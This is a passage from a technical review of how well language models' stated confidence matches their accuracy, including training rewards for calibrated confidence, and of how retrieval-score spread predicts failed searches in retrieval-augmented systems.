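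The five reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six ordinary chat models. Their average ECE was 0.037, against 0.150 for the chat models, and the correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94, against 0.48. Their guesses were hardly more accurate (54.2% against 52.8%, where the best possible score was 56.8%). LifeEval is a favourable case, however, because the difficulty is visible in the question. A one-year margin is clearly harder to hit than a 20-year one, whereas a question about an obscure fact may look just like a question about a famous one.

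The effect of difficulty also complicates comparisons over time. Scale AI publishes calibration errors, calculated from stated confidence, for models that take Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han (2025) reported significantly lower calibration errors for o3 and o4-mini than for their predecessors. Higher accuracy can explain part of such a drop, as it probably did for Leng and colleagues' Llama model. Claude Fable 5 leads Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranking with 55.5%, far above the early scores.

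### A test on open mathematical problems

Because developers seldom publish calibration figures, most evidence about the newest models comes from outside researchers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026. They asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then attempted them all. An audit left 87 problems that were clearly stated and had still been open when the model made its forecasts.

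The model solved nine of them, or 10%, but its forecasts averaged 62%, which implied about 54 solutions. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by forecasting 50% every time. Forecasting 10% every time would have scored about 0.09.

The forecasts were better at ranking the problems than at estimating the probability of success. The ranking had an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, and five of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited computing time would do well to start with the first group. But the AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes, and several of them depended on related arguments.

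The design also made overconfidence more likely, because the model kept only problems that it rated at 50% or higher, and such a list will contain many that it overrated. The model also gave its forecasts before it started work, so they show how well it predicts success, which may differ from how well it recognises a bad proof once it has written one.

### Few distinct values

Models asked to state their confidence from 0 to 100 use only a handful of the available values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to classify sentences from SST-2, a standard test, as positive or negative. The model used eight distinct confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. They saw the same pattern in two models and four datasets. In Michael and colleagues'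 LifeEval test, 91.4% of the chat models' confidence values were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models.

These ties limit what a user can do with the scores. If half the answers have 95% confidence, no threshold can hold back only the weakest tenth of that group. Ties also affect published rankings. A plot of accuracy against the share of answers rejected has points only where a threshold can fall, and researchers must choose how to connect them. Merdjanovska and colleagues, who recommend steps, found that switching between steps and straight lines moved agreement among sampled answers from the best-ranked method to the worst.

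Their remedy is to average the numbers the model could have written, weighted by the probability it gave each one. Suppose a model writes "95" after giving 95 a probability of 0.6, 90 a probability of 0.3 and 80 a probability of 0.1. The weighted average is 92, while another answer marked "95" might average 94. This separates tied answers without another call. It improved the area under the accuracy-rejection curve by 2.3 points over the stated number alone, but it only works when the provider reveals token probabilities.

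Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, ran 24,000 trials on four models and also found stated confidence near the top of the scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated an average confidence of 97.9% and got 70.9% right. Their broader claim, that the weakest models are the most overconfident, needs better data. It relies on Kimi K2, which got 6.6% right on a test where guessing among four options would give about 25%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they report an average confidence of 86.0 with a standard deviation of 41.0, but on a scale from 0 to 100 the largest standard deviation possible with that average is 34.7. Kimi K2's score and Haiku's standard deviation both suggest errors in reading the models' output.

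### The same answer with different numbers

Meyer and colleagues tested how much the wording of the request affects stated confidence by keeping each model's answer fixed and asking again for its confidence. One version rephrased the request, and another asked for the probability that the answer was wrong. Stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average for the two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The wording alone moved between 4% and 9% of answers above or below an 80% threshold.

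Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, examined a problem in comparing stated confidence with token probability. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Across the 20 pairings, stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433 and an average AUROC of 0.702. The token probability score was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which depends on the text before the answer.

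When Kim and Kang placed the answer after the bare question, its token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568, so stated confidence looked much better. When they placed it after the prompt that had originally produced it, the AUROC rose to 0.757, and token probability did better than stated confidence. The answers, correctness labels and stated numbers were the same in both cases. In 8 of the 20 pairings, the two methods switched rank by more than chance could explain. Most of the shift came from the instructions in the prompt. This may be one reason earlier papers disagree about which method works better, and it means that a developer should test a confidence score with the exact prompt the finished system will use.

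In another test, the model's reply already contained an answer, and the model filled in only the probability. For TriviaQA questions with several accepted spellings, its confidence was 11 points higher for the dataset's main answer than for the first listed alternative, although both were correct. The main answer was usually closer to the model's own phrasing.

Right answers got only 5.6 points more stated confidence than plausible wrong answers taken from another model. The right answer got less confidence in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%. When a model had got a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the true one. Answers borrowed from unrelated questions got 18% on average, so stated confidence does respond to gross mistakes. Like the substitution test of Zhao and colleagues, these results suggest that stated confidence partly tracks how closely an answer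 resembles the model's own, which makes it a weak check on answers from elsewhere.

### Where self-report does well

By contrast, Meyer and colleagues measured AUROCs of about 0.95 for the stated confidence of two models on TriviaQA. For the same models, agreement between the original answer and three further samples reached only 0.765 and 0.790. The five authors list "DreamAI" as their only affiliation. They describe their method carefully and say that their repository includes the prompts and the decisions from their manual check, so the main question is how much can be concluded from the sample.

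DeepSeek Flash got only nine of 99 questions wrong, so one more error, stated with more confidence than any right answer, would have lowered its AUROC from 0.956 to 0.860. The comparison also puts agreement at a disadvantage, because three samples allow only four scores (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1) and so produce many ties. The study is good evidence that strong models can flag many of their errors on easy trivia, but it doesn't show that stated confidence beats agreement in general.

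A small extension to longer text was less encouraging. DeepSeek Flash wrote 100 biographical claims and stated its confidence in each, and the researchers could confirm or refute 88 of them using Wikipedia. The average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and still 83% for the five that Wikipedia contradicted.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues found larger differences between tasks in ConfidenceBench, which has four kinds of multiple-choice question. On calculations, nearly all models were highly accurate and suitably confident. On questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, the better models mostly stated 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly from four options. They were right more often than that, so they were slightly underconfident. Models were most overconfident on puzzles about moving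 objects and requests for an exact word from a book, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst on these.

That model had a Brier score of 0.367, while a random guesser who states 25% confidence would get 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score among the models, 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 0.105. Within each generation, larger models did better than smaller ones. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, with no further gain at high effort.

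Larger models get lower Brier scores partly because they answer more accurately. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) compared five models, from Ministral-3-3B to a frontier model, on three sets of questions. With the best self-evaluation method in each case, how well confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones did not depend systematically on model size or on how specialised the questions were. Some of those methods draw several samples, so the result doesn't apply only to a single stated number. Still, a small model's confidence may sort its answers about as well as a large model's, even when more of its answers are wrong.

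Stated confidence looks most useful for short factual questions and calculations, especially with strong reasoning models. It is least reliable when the model has to recall exact details or predict whether it will succeed at a long task.

### A reward for the true probability

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained models with a reward that pays for an accurate number. The model answers a question and states a confidence $p$ between 0 and 1. It earns $2p-p^2$ if the answer is right and $-p^2$ if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is

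$$q(2p-p^2)-(1-q)p^2=2qp-p^2=q^2-(p-q)^2$$

In the last form, the term $(p-q)^2$ is never negative and is zero only when $p=q$, so the model scores highest on average by stating the true probability. If the true chance is 30%, for example, stating 90% scores −0.27 on average, stating 50% scores 0.05 and stating 30% scores 0.09.

A simpler reward, which adds the stated confidence $p$ for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one, would not lead the model to state its actual chance $q$ of being right. The expected reward is $(2q-1)p$, so the model would do best by stating 100% whenever $q$ was above half and 0% whenever it was below.

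The squared version is the Brier score in another form. With $y=1$ for a right answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one, both cases reduce to $y-(p-y)^2$, which is one point for being right minus the squared error of the stated confidence $p$. A model cannot gain by deliberately giving bad answers and admitting they are bad, because a model that honestly states its chance $q$ of being right scores $q^2$ on average, which increases with $q$.

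### Results with this reward

Guo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with this reward and tested it on factual questions. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, but average stated confidence fell from 87% to 40%. They report that ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166.

The first ECE figure cannot be right under the usual definition. Gaps of opposite sign do not cancel in ECE, so it must be at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which was 0.52 before training. If the other figures are correct, the true improvement was larger than reported. The final ECEs in the paper's other comparisons are between 0.036 and 0.133.

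The Brier score is more informative here. A model that always stated its overall accuracy of 35.8% as its confidence would score 0.230. The trained model scored 0.166, which is better, so training did more than lower every stated confidence. Questions on which the model stated at least 70% confidence had an average success rate of 24% before training and 78% afterwards.

Simpler repairs achieved less. Before any repair, 88.5% of the model's wrong answers had a stated confidence above 50%. Temperature scaling, which adjusts the finished scores with a single fitted parameter, left 69.4% of wrong answers above that level. It also cannot change their order. Training the model to copy prepared confidence labels brought the share down to between 7% and 9%, but exact-match accuracy fell from 24.5% to about 22%. The reward brought it to 3.2% and raised accuracy to 27.4%. (Guo and colleagues also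 trained a version that emits a warning tag while it reasons.)

The hard-easy effect persisted after training, with the model underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. On TriviaQA, the easiest of the five question sets, the trained model got 68% right, but its average confidence works out to about 48%. Its ECE there barely improved, from 0.242 to 0.211, because underconfidence replaced overconfidence. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it got 28% right with an average confidence of about 44%. The trained model also used only seven distinct confidence values. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained the same way used eight, most of them low.

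### Teaching the model to use low numbers

A reward can favour a number only if the model sometimes states it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three small open models before such training and found that fewer than 5% had a confidence below 0.5. They show why this slows learning. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states the value $c_i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for stating it, and $J$ the average reward over all values. The pressure on the raw score $\eta_i$ behind that value is

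$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, but the model states 90% confidence in 98 of 100 samples and 30% in the other two. Stating 30% gets a much higher reward, but because the model rarely does so, the training pressure towards it is only 0.007. If the model stated both equally often, the pressure would be 0.09, about 13 times as strong. Even after reward training on mathematics, one model's average confidence dropped by only 9.7% from an easier set of problems to a harder one, while its accuracy dropped by 39.1%.

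Wang and colleagues add a preparatory stage called CalibSFT. The model answers each training question 50 times, which gives a success rate $q_x$. Each answer then gets the confidence target

$$c^*=\tfrac12 q_x+\tfrac12 z$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model solves a question in 80% of attempts, its right answers get a target of 0.9 and its wrong ones 0.4. The average of these targets is 0.8, the true success rate. The researchers then select equally many examples for each target value, so that the model practises the whole scale. For wrong answers they train only the confidence number, to avoid teaching the faulty reasoning.

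*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows what can happen when a model is trained on almost no low confidence targets. The preregistered experiment trained Gemma 3 4B on confidence targets derived from ten sampled answers per question. To avoid training on errors, it kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, which removed 893 of the 2,000 questions and nearly all the low targets. The experiment failed by its registered criteria. AUROC on held-out TriviaQA questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 points.

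Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions, an unplanned change. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. Nearly all of the model's stated confidences were now either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it marked 5% and 77.1% of those it marked 95%, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. Its stated confidence therefore worked as a rough pass-or-fail flag, but not as a probability. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points, about as much as in the first attempt, so training on wrong answers was probably not the main cause of the drop.

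Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples and describes the trained number as a compressed version of that signal. But the 0.999 comes from counting how many samples were correct, which requires the answer key. A working system could not compute that score, so the loss from compression is not a meaningful figure.

### Do the gains carry over?

Guo and colleagues tested only factual question answering, so their results are weak evidence about other kinds of task. In a better test, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and measured it on eight sets of mathematical problems and eight sets of other questions, mostly factual. The RLCR reward in the table is the same $y-(p-y)^2$ that Guo and colleagues used.

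| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Reward only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The gains carry over in part to tasks other than mathematics. With both stages, ECE on those tasks fell by more than half but remained about twice as high as on mathematics. AUROC rose by only 0.056 on them, compared with 0.144 on mathematics. CalibSFT alone made stated confidence on the other tasks more realistic but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding CalibSFT before the reward stage helped with all five reward methods that Wang and colleagues tried, and average accuracy did not fall.

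Cacioli's second model showed a similar limit. Its AUROC on MMLU, which was not in its training data, rose from 0.535 to 0.616, far below the 0.774 it reached on new TriviaQA questions. Its MMLU accuracy also rose from 54.2% to 77.4% and the format of its answers changed, so it is hard to tell how much of either gain reflects better self-assessment. A developer who trains a model to state calibrated confidence on one kind of question would need labelled examples from a new task to know whether answers given with 80% confidence are still correct 80% of the time.

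## What the pattern of retrieval scores reveals

The search step in a RAG system scores the passages it finds before the model starts writing. These scores are some evidence about the answer, and reading them takes no extra computation. A high score for the best passage is a weak sign that the search has succeeded. The way the scores fall from the first passage to the later ones is usually a moderately better sign. Many developers use the scores more simply, discarding any passage that scores below a threshold.

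### How a passage gets its score

Most current systems use a *dense retriever*. Its encoder, a neural network, turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the system returns the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction. The usual retrieval score is the cosine of the angle between the question vector $q$ and the passage vector $d$:

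$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{\sum_j q_j d_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j d_j^2}}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. For the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Older systems use BM25, a formula that counts the words a passage shares with the question, gives more weight to rare words and corrects for the passage's length. BM25 scores have no upper limit.

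Developers train an encoder on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage about it, so that their vectors end up closer than those of unrelated texts. This makes the cosine similarity between two vectors a good measure of whether the texts share a subject, but the training does not tie a similarity of 0.85 to an 85% chance that the passage contains the answer.

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested whether retrievers score a passage higher when it contains the answer. They edited Wikipedia passages, using 250 questions for each test. For the question "What is the sister city of Leonessa?", one version of a passage opened with a sentence naming the twin town, and the other opened with a different sentence about Leonessa. The rest of the text was the same. The best of the six retrievers gave clearly higher scores to the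 versions with the answer, but one retriever, trained without labelled questions, gave them lower scores on average.

A harsher test combined several weaknesses. In one example, the question was who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. A short text that repeated the game's name three times and mentioned its mixed reviews scored higher than a passage that named the publisher in the middle of sentences about a Nigerian town. Even the strongest retrievers gave the higher score to the passage with the answer in fewer than 10% of such pairs. Fayyaz and colleagues designed these pairs to cause failures, so the figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary searches fail.

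The score can also reflect what the retriever learned in training. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) compared passages that differed only in the answer they named. All eight retrievers tended to score a passage higher when it named an answer that the retriever's own network already rated as likely. This held even when the passage stated the wrong relation, such as where someone died when the question was where they were born. A high score may therefore partly reflect the retriever's own guess at the answer.

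### Judging a search by its own results

Search engineers faced the same problem long before language models. *Query performance prediction* is the attempt to estimate how well a search went without asking anyone to judge the documents. An early method came from Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft (2002), in *Predicting Query Performance*, who compared the vocabulary of the matching documents with that of the whole collection:

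$$\text{clarity}=\sum_{w}P(w\mid Q)\,\log_2\frac{P(w\mid Q)}{P_{\text{coll}}(w)}$$

Here $P(w\mid Q)$ is the frequency of the word $w$ in documents that match the query $Q$, with better matches counting more, and $P_{\text{coll}}(w)$ is its frequency in the collection. If the matching documents share a topic, a few words such as "bank" and "lend" are far more common in them than elsewhere, so clarity is high. A query about changes in the prime lending rate scored 2.85, while a vague one about adjustments after "federal action" scored 0.37. Across six sets of test queries, the rank correlation between clarity and search quality ranged from 0.37 to 0.58, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings.

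Cronen-Townsend and colleagues also found a failure that no later refinement has removed. Several of their queries concerned the finances of the telephone company MCI, and one wrongly expanded the initials to "Multiport Communications Interface". That query had a high clarity score but retrieved nothing relevant. A search can return a coherent set of documents on the wrong topic, and a measure computed from the results alone cannot detect the mistake.

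Later methods used retrieval scores instead of vocabulary. Cummins, in *Predicting Query Performance Directly from Score Distributions*, showed how to infer a standard measure of search quality from a statistical model of the scores. The best-known score-based method is normalized query commitment (NQC), which Shtok, Kurland and colleagues (2012) proposed in *Predicting query performance by query-drift estimation*. They used the standard deviation of the top scores to estimate how far the list of results had drifted into unrelated topics. A well-defined query should give a few documents much higher scores than the rest, so scores that are close together suggest drift. *Query-specific Variable Depth Pooling via Query Performance Prediction* (2023) gives the classical formula, which divides this standard deviation by the score of the whole collection so that queries with generally higher scores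 don't automatically look better.

### The measures on two lists

Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *The Magnitude Mirage*, compared six measures that need only the top $k$ scores, $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots\ge s_k$. The simplest is the top score, $s_1$. The others measure spread. With $\mu$ as the average of the $k$ scores, the main ones are

$$\text{gap}=s_1-s_k,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(s_i-\mu)^2}$$

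$$\text{NQC}=\frac{\sigma}{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}|s_i|},\qquad \text{LSMV}=s_1\,\sigma$$

This version of NQC divides by the average top-$k$ score, which is easier to obtain from a dense retriever than a score for the whole collection. LSMV (linearized score magnitude and variance) simplifies a formula from *Query Performance Prediction By Considering Score Magnitude and Variance Together* (2014). LSMV is high only when the best passage has a high score and the scores are well spread. The sixth measure computes the standard deviation of the first two scores, the first three and so on up to $k$, and keeps the largest.

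Suppose two searches return five passages each, with these invented scores:

| Measure | Flat list (0.85, 0.84, 0.83, 0.83, 0.82) | Steep list (0.85, 0.61, 0.60, 0.58, 0.56) |
|---|---|---|
| Top score | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gap | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Standard deviation | 0.010 | 0.106 |
| NQC | 0.012 | 0.166 |
| LSMV | 0.009 | 0.090 |
| Largest standard deviation | 0.010 | 0.120 |

A threshold on the top score gives the same result for both searches. Every other measure is at least nine times as high for the steep list, in which one passage stands out. A search tends to produce a flat list when many passages share the question's subject but none matches the question especially well.

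But a list can be flat even when the search has found the right passages. If a collection holds five copies of the press release that answers the question, all five will score about the same. A steep list can also have a single wrong passage at the top, as might happen with the query about the "Multiport Communications Interface". Whether spread is useful depends on how often these exceptions occur in real searches.

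### Eleven retrievers and 28 datasets

Holdcroft and colleagues tested the six measures with 11 retrievers on 28 datasets. Four datasets from BEIR need only ordinary search by meaning. Twelve from TEMPO involve conditions about time, and twelve from BRIGHT need reasoning to recognize a relevant document, for example because it uses the same theorem as the question in a different setting. A search counted as successful if at least one relevant document was among the top $k$ results, where $k$ was usually 25. The table shows how well two of the measures separated successful searches from failed ones, as an average AUROC over the 11 retrievers.

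| Kind of search | Datasets | Top score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (BEIR) | 4 | 0.689 | 0.748 |
| Conditions about time (TEMPO) | 12 | 0.584 | 0.662 |
| Logical reasoning (BRIGHT) | 12 | 0.552 | 0.622 |

On the reasoning questions, the top score had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.61 for every retriever, little better than guessing. Holdcroft and colleagues attribute this to how developers train retrievers. Passages on the right subject score highly even if they break a condition in the question, such as a date, so a failed search can have as high a top score as a successful one.

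The gap did better than the top score on 23 of the 28 datasets, but the gain varied widely. On one set of theorem questions, the gap's AUROC was 0.770, against 0.523 for the top score. On quantitative finance questions the gap did worse, at 0.560 against 0.615. On legal questions it did better, at 0.511 against 0.404, but that is still close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

Using a measure of spread matters much more than which one a developer chooses. For a given dense retriever, the AUROCs of these measures usually differed by no more than about 0.02, while switching from the top score to one of them often gained 0.05 to 0.16. Holdcroft and colleagues write that every such measure beats the top score in all settings, but their tables contain exceptions. On ordinary searches, BM25's top score had an AUROC of 0.701, compared with 0.695 for its gap. On the same kind of search, the top score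 of ReasonIR, a retriever trained for reasoning questions, had an AUROC of 0.621, compared with 0.583 for its NQC.

Finding one relevant document among 25 is also a lenient test, since many systems pass only a few passages to the model. With a limit of five documents, the gap's average advantage on ordinary searches falls from about 0.06 to 0.04.

### From search scores to correct answers

Another experiment tested whether the scores predict correct answers. The language model Qwen3.6-27B received the top five documents for each of 1,384 BRIGHT questions and had to answer. A second model, GPT-4o, graded the answers against documents known to be relevant. Holdcroft and colleagues then calculated how accurate a system would be if it answered only the questions with the highest confidence.

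| Coverage | Accuracy, chosen by top score | Accuracy, chosen by gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.8% | 74.1% |
| 25% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 64.5% | 68.8% |
| 100% | 63.5% | 63.5% |

Choosing which questions to answer by top score was barely better than answering everything, and choosing by gap was moderately better. Even when the system declined nine questions out of ten, about a quarter of its answers were wrong. The AUROC for answer correctness was 0.573 for the gap and 0.513 for the top score, so neither measure ranks answers well.

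The averages also depend heavily on one retriever, Qwen2. Its accuracy was 39.1% on the tenth of questions with the highest top scores, compared with 65.8% on all questions and 76.8% on the tenth with the largest gaps. Without Qwen2, the gap's average advantage at 10% coverage falls from 8.3 points to 6.0. For two retrievers, BM25 and RaDeR, choosing by top score worked better at this coverage. Each retriever's accuracy at 10% coverage is based on only about 138 questions, so differences of a few points for a single retriever could be chance. The text describes this experiment as covering 11 retrievers, but the detailed results list 14, which matches the reported total of 19,376 pairs of question and retriever.

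One reason for the weak results may be that the search had limited influence on the answers. Accuracy without abstention was between 59.9% and 65.8% for all 14 retrievers, despite their very different designs. The model probably answered many questions from what it had learned in training, and it can also fail when given the right document. Retrieval scores can't account for either possibility.

### When the top score does better

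The ranking of the measures can reverse on simpler questions. In *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) had Llama-3-8B answer 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, using two retrieved documents for each. They scored each answer by its word overlap with the reference answer, then calculated the rank correlation between these scores and each predictor.

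| Search method | Top score | NQC |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.161 | 0.061 |
| BM25, reordered by a neural model | 0.222 | −0.129 |
| E5 (dense retriever) | 0.234 | 0.121 |

The top score was a better predictor than NQC with all three methods, and NQC predicted in the wrong direction with one. *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025) gives a reason to expect the top score to work well, because neural retrievers' scores reflect relevance more accurately than those of older methods, so a high score for the first document should be more informative. This reasoning is more plausible for short factual questions, where a passage on the right subject often contains the answer, than for BRIGHT's reasoning problems. The two studies also calculated NQC differently and predicted different outcomes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of question type.

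All of these correlations are low. Tian and colleagues also tried predictors that use the passage vectors as well as the scores. One measures how tightly the question and the top documents cluster, and another compares the similarity among the highest-ranked documents with that among the lowest-ranked. The highest correlation for a single predictor was 0.299, and the best predictor for E5 differed from the best for the other two methods. Combining five predictors gave correlations between 0.245 and 0.295. As the number of documents rose from two to ten with E5, accuracy fell for predictors available before the model answers.

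Changing the test questions can reverse which measure better predicts search quality. Vlachou and Macdonald (2023), in *On Coherence-based Predictors for Dense Query Performance Prediction*, compared measures on two years of the same search competition, with 43 and 54 queries. For one dense retriever, the rank correlation between NQC, a measure of score spread, and search quality was 0.463 in the first year, against 0.316 for the top score, but 0.082 in the second, against 0.285. None of their predictors was consistently the best. A developer should therefore compare the top score with at least one measure of spread on the system's own questions, using many more than 50.

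### Learning from 24 features

A single number such as the gap discards most of the list. Veselý, Průšek and Franc (2026), in *Your Retriever Already Knows*, trained a classifier on 24 features instead. Fifteen describe the shape of the score list. One of these is the share of the drop that comes at the very first step:

$$\frac{s_1-s_2}{s_1-s_{10}}$$

If the fifth score replaces the tenth, this value is 0.33 for the invented flat list and 0.83 for the invented steep one. Four more features summarize similarity across the whole collection, such as the average score of all its pages. The last five describe the question's form, including its length and whether it contains digits. The classifier uses no text from the documents.

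The main test used 14,514 questions about page images from eight domains, including physics, finance and pharmaceuticals. A search counted as successful if at least one of the top ten pages was enough to answer the question. Veselý and colleagues trained a small neural network for each domain on 80% of its questions and tested it on the rest.

| Method | AUROC | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Top score | 0.593 | 7 microseconds |
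| 18 features from earlier research | 0.835 | 2.7 milliseconds |
| 24 features | 0.856 | 2 milliseconds |
| Language model that reads the pages | 0.649 | 6.3 seconds |

The language model in the last row, Qwen3.5-35B, ran on local machines and rated its confidence that the pages were sufficient from 0 to 100. It was overconfident when the search had failed, averaging 0.77, or 0.56 after rescaling, while the classifier averaged 0.37.

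The comparison favours the classifier, however, because it was trained on more than a thousand labelled questions in each domain, whereas the language model's prompt contained three examples. The 18 older features also came within 0.021 of the 24 new ones, so most of the improvement over the top score seems to come from training on many features rather than from the particular features chosen.

### The Czech nuclear regulator

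Veselý and colleagues began this work for a question-answering system at SÚJB, the Czech nuclear regulator. A wrong answer could have serious consequences, and the documents are too sensitive to send to an outside model provider, so the confidence score had to be computed on local machines. The collection contained 517 pages from five regulatory documents. No real user questions were available, so the researchers had GPT-4o write 1,510, including 500 on topics the collection didn't cover.

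On 302 test questions, with success defined as a sufficient page in the top five, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.893, compared with 0.832 for the local language model and 0.552 for the top score. The language model did much better here than in the main test. The classifier was best at recognizing questions about missing topics, separating them from answerable questions with an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.489 for the top score. Questions about missing topics typically produced flat score lists.

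Among answerable questions, the classifier was worse at telling whether the search had found the right page (AUROC 0.764). With a threshold of 0.5, the system would have answered 12% of the unanswerable questions, though adding the language model's rating as a feature cut this to 6% or 7%.

Real questions may be harder. GPT-4o wrote the answerable questions from the pages themselves, so their wording may match the pages better than a user's would. A completely absent topic is also probably easier to detect than a missing detail of a topic the documents cover.

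### A new domain

Veselý and colleagues tested the classifier without labelled examples from the target domain by training it on seven of the eight domains in the main test and applying it to the eighth. Its average AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.706. Its lead over the language model, which needed no training on any domain, shrank from about 0.21 to 0.06.

A smaller set of 13 features did slightly better, at 0.719. But the researchers chose those features to maximize this same cross-domain score, so the score on a new domain may be lower. They also used only one retriever. Some of the 24 features count the passages that score above 0.7 or 0.8, and those counts mean something different with another retriever.

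### Why thresholds do not transfer

Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared the scores that six widely used encoders gave to the same 1,379 sentence pairs, which people had already rated for similarity. The encoders' rankings of the pairs matched the human rankings about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86, but their absolute scores differed widely. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 out of 1 with one encoder and 0.19 with another.

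Part of the difference comes from a setting in training, also called temperature. A common training method gives the matching passage $d^+$ this share of the total probability over all candidate passages $d$:

$$\frac{e^{\cos(q,d^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{d}e^{\cos(q,d)/\tau}}$$

E5 uses a temperature $\tau$ of 0.01, which multiplies every difference in cosine similarity by 100. A passage scoring 0.85 then gets about 148 ($e^5$) times the weight of one scoring 0.80. Since a difference of 0.05 separates the two almost completely, pushing the scores of unrelated passages towards zero would barely reduce the training loss. In Tacheny's test, 82.6% of the E5 encoder's scores were at least 0.8.

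The same problem occurs outside document search. In *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026), which uses encoders to find similar code, a score of 0.71 is already a strong match for one small encoder, while another requires about 0.92.

Measures of spread have the same problem. Suppose a second retriever ranks every passage as before but compresses the scores into a narrower band, turning each score $s$ into $0.7+0.2s$. The steep list becomes (0.87, 0.822, 0.82, 0.816, 0.812), and its gap falls from 0.29 to 0.058. The flat list's gap falls from 0.03 to 0.006. The gap still ranks the two searches correctly, so its AUROC is unchanged. But both gaps are now below 0.1, a threshold that separated the original lists. NQC also falls, from 0.166 to 0.026 for the steep list, because dividing by the average score doesn't remove the effect of adding 0.7.

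Tacheny corrects this by fitting a curve for each encoder that converts its cosines into human similarity ratings. The curve only rises, so it never reverses the order of two pairs. Before the correction, people judged between 29% and 73% of the pairs that passed a threshold of 0.8 to be similar, depending on the encoder. Afterwards, they judged between 79% and 86% to be similar for all six encoders. The converted scores no longer matched human ratings on two other datasets, whose raters had different instructions, but the encoders remained comparable with one another.

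The conversion doesn't make the scores better at finding failed searches, and the converted scores still measure similarity. To get the chance that a passage contains the answer, a developer would have to fit the curve to questions whose passages someone had checked for the answer.

A threshold can fail even if the retriever stays the same, because the scores also depend on the collection. As a collection grows, it tends to contain more near misses for any question, which raises the lower scores on the list and narrows the gap. A query's meaning can also depend on the collection. Cronen-Townsend and colleagues describe a user who searches a collection of 1988 news articles for "World Cup", hoping to read about soccer, and gets mostly articles about chess tournaments. The same query would probably work well in a collection of sports news from a year when soccer dominated. A developer who changes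 the encoder or adds many documents therefore needs to set the threshold again, using questions from the new system with known results.

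## From finding the right page to giving the right answer

At best, retrieval scores show whether the search found the right page. For the answer to be true, the page must also be correct, up to date and complete enough to answer the question, and the model must use it faithfully.

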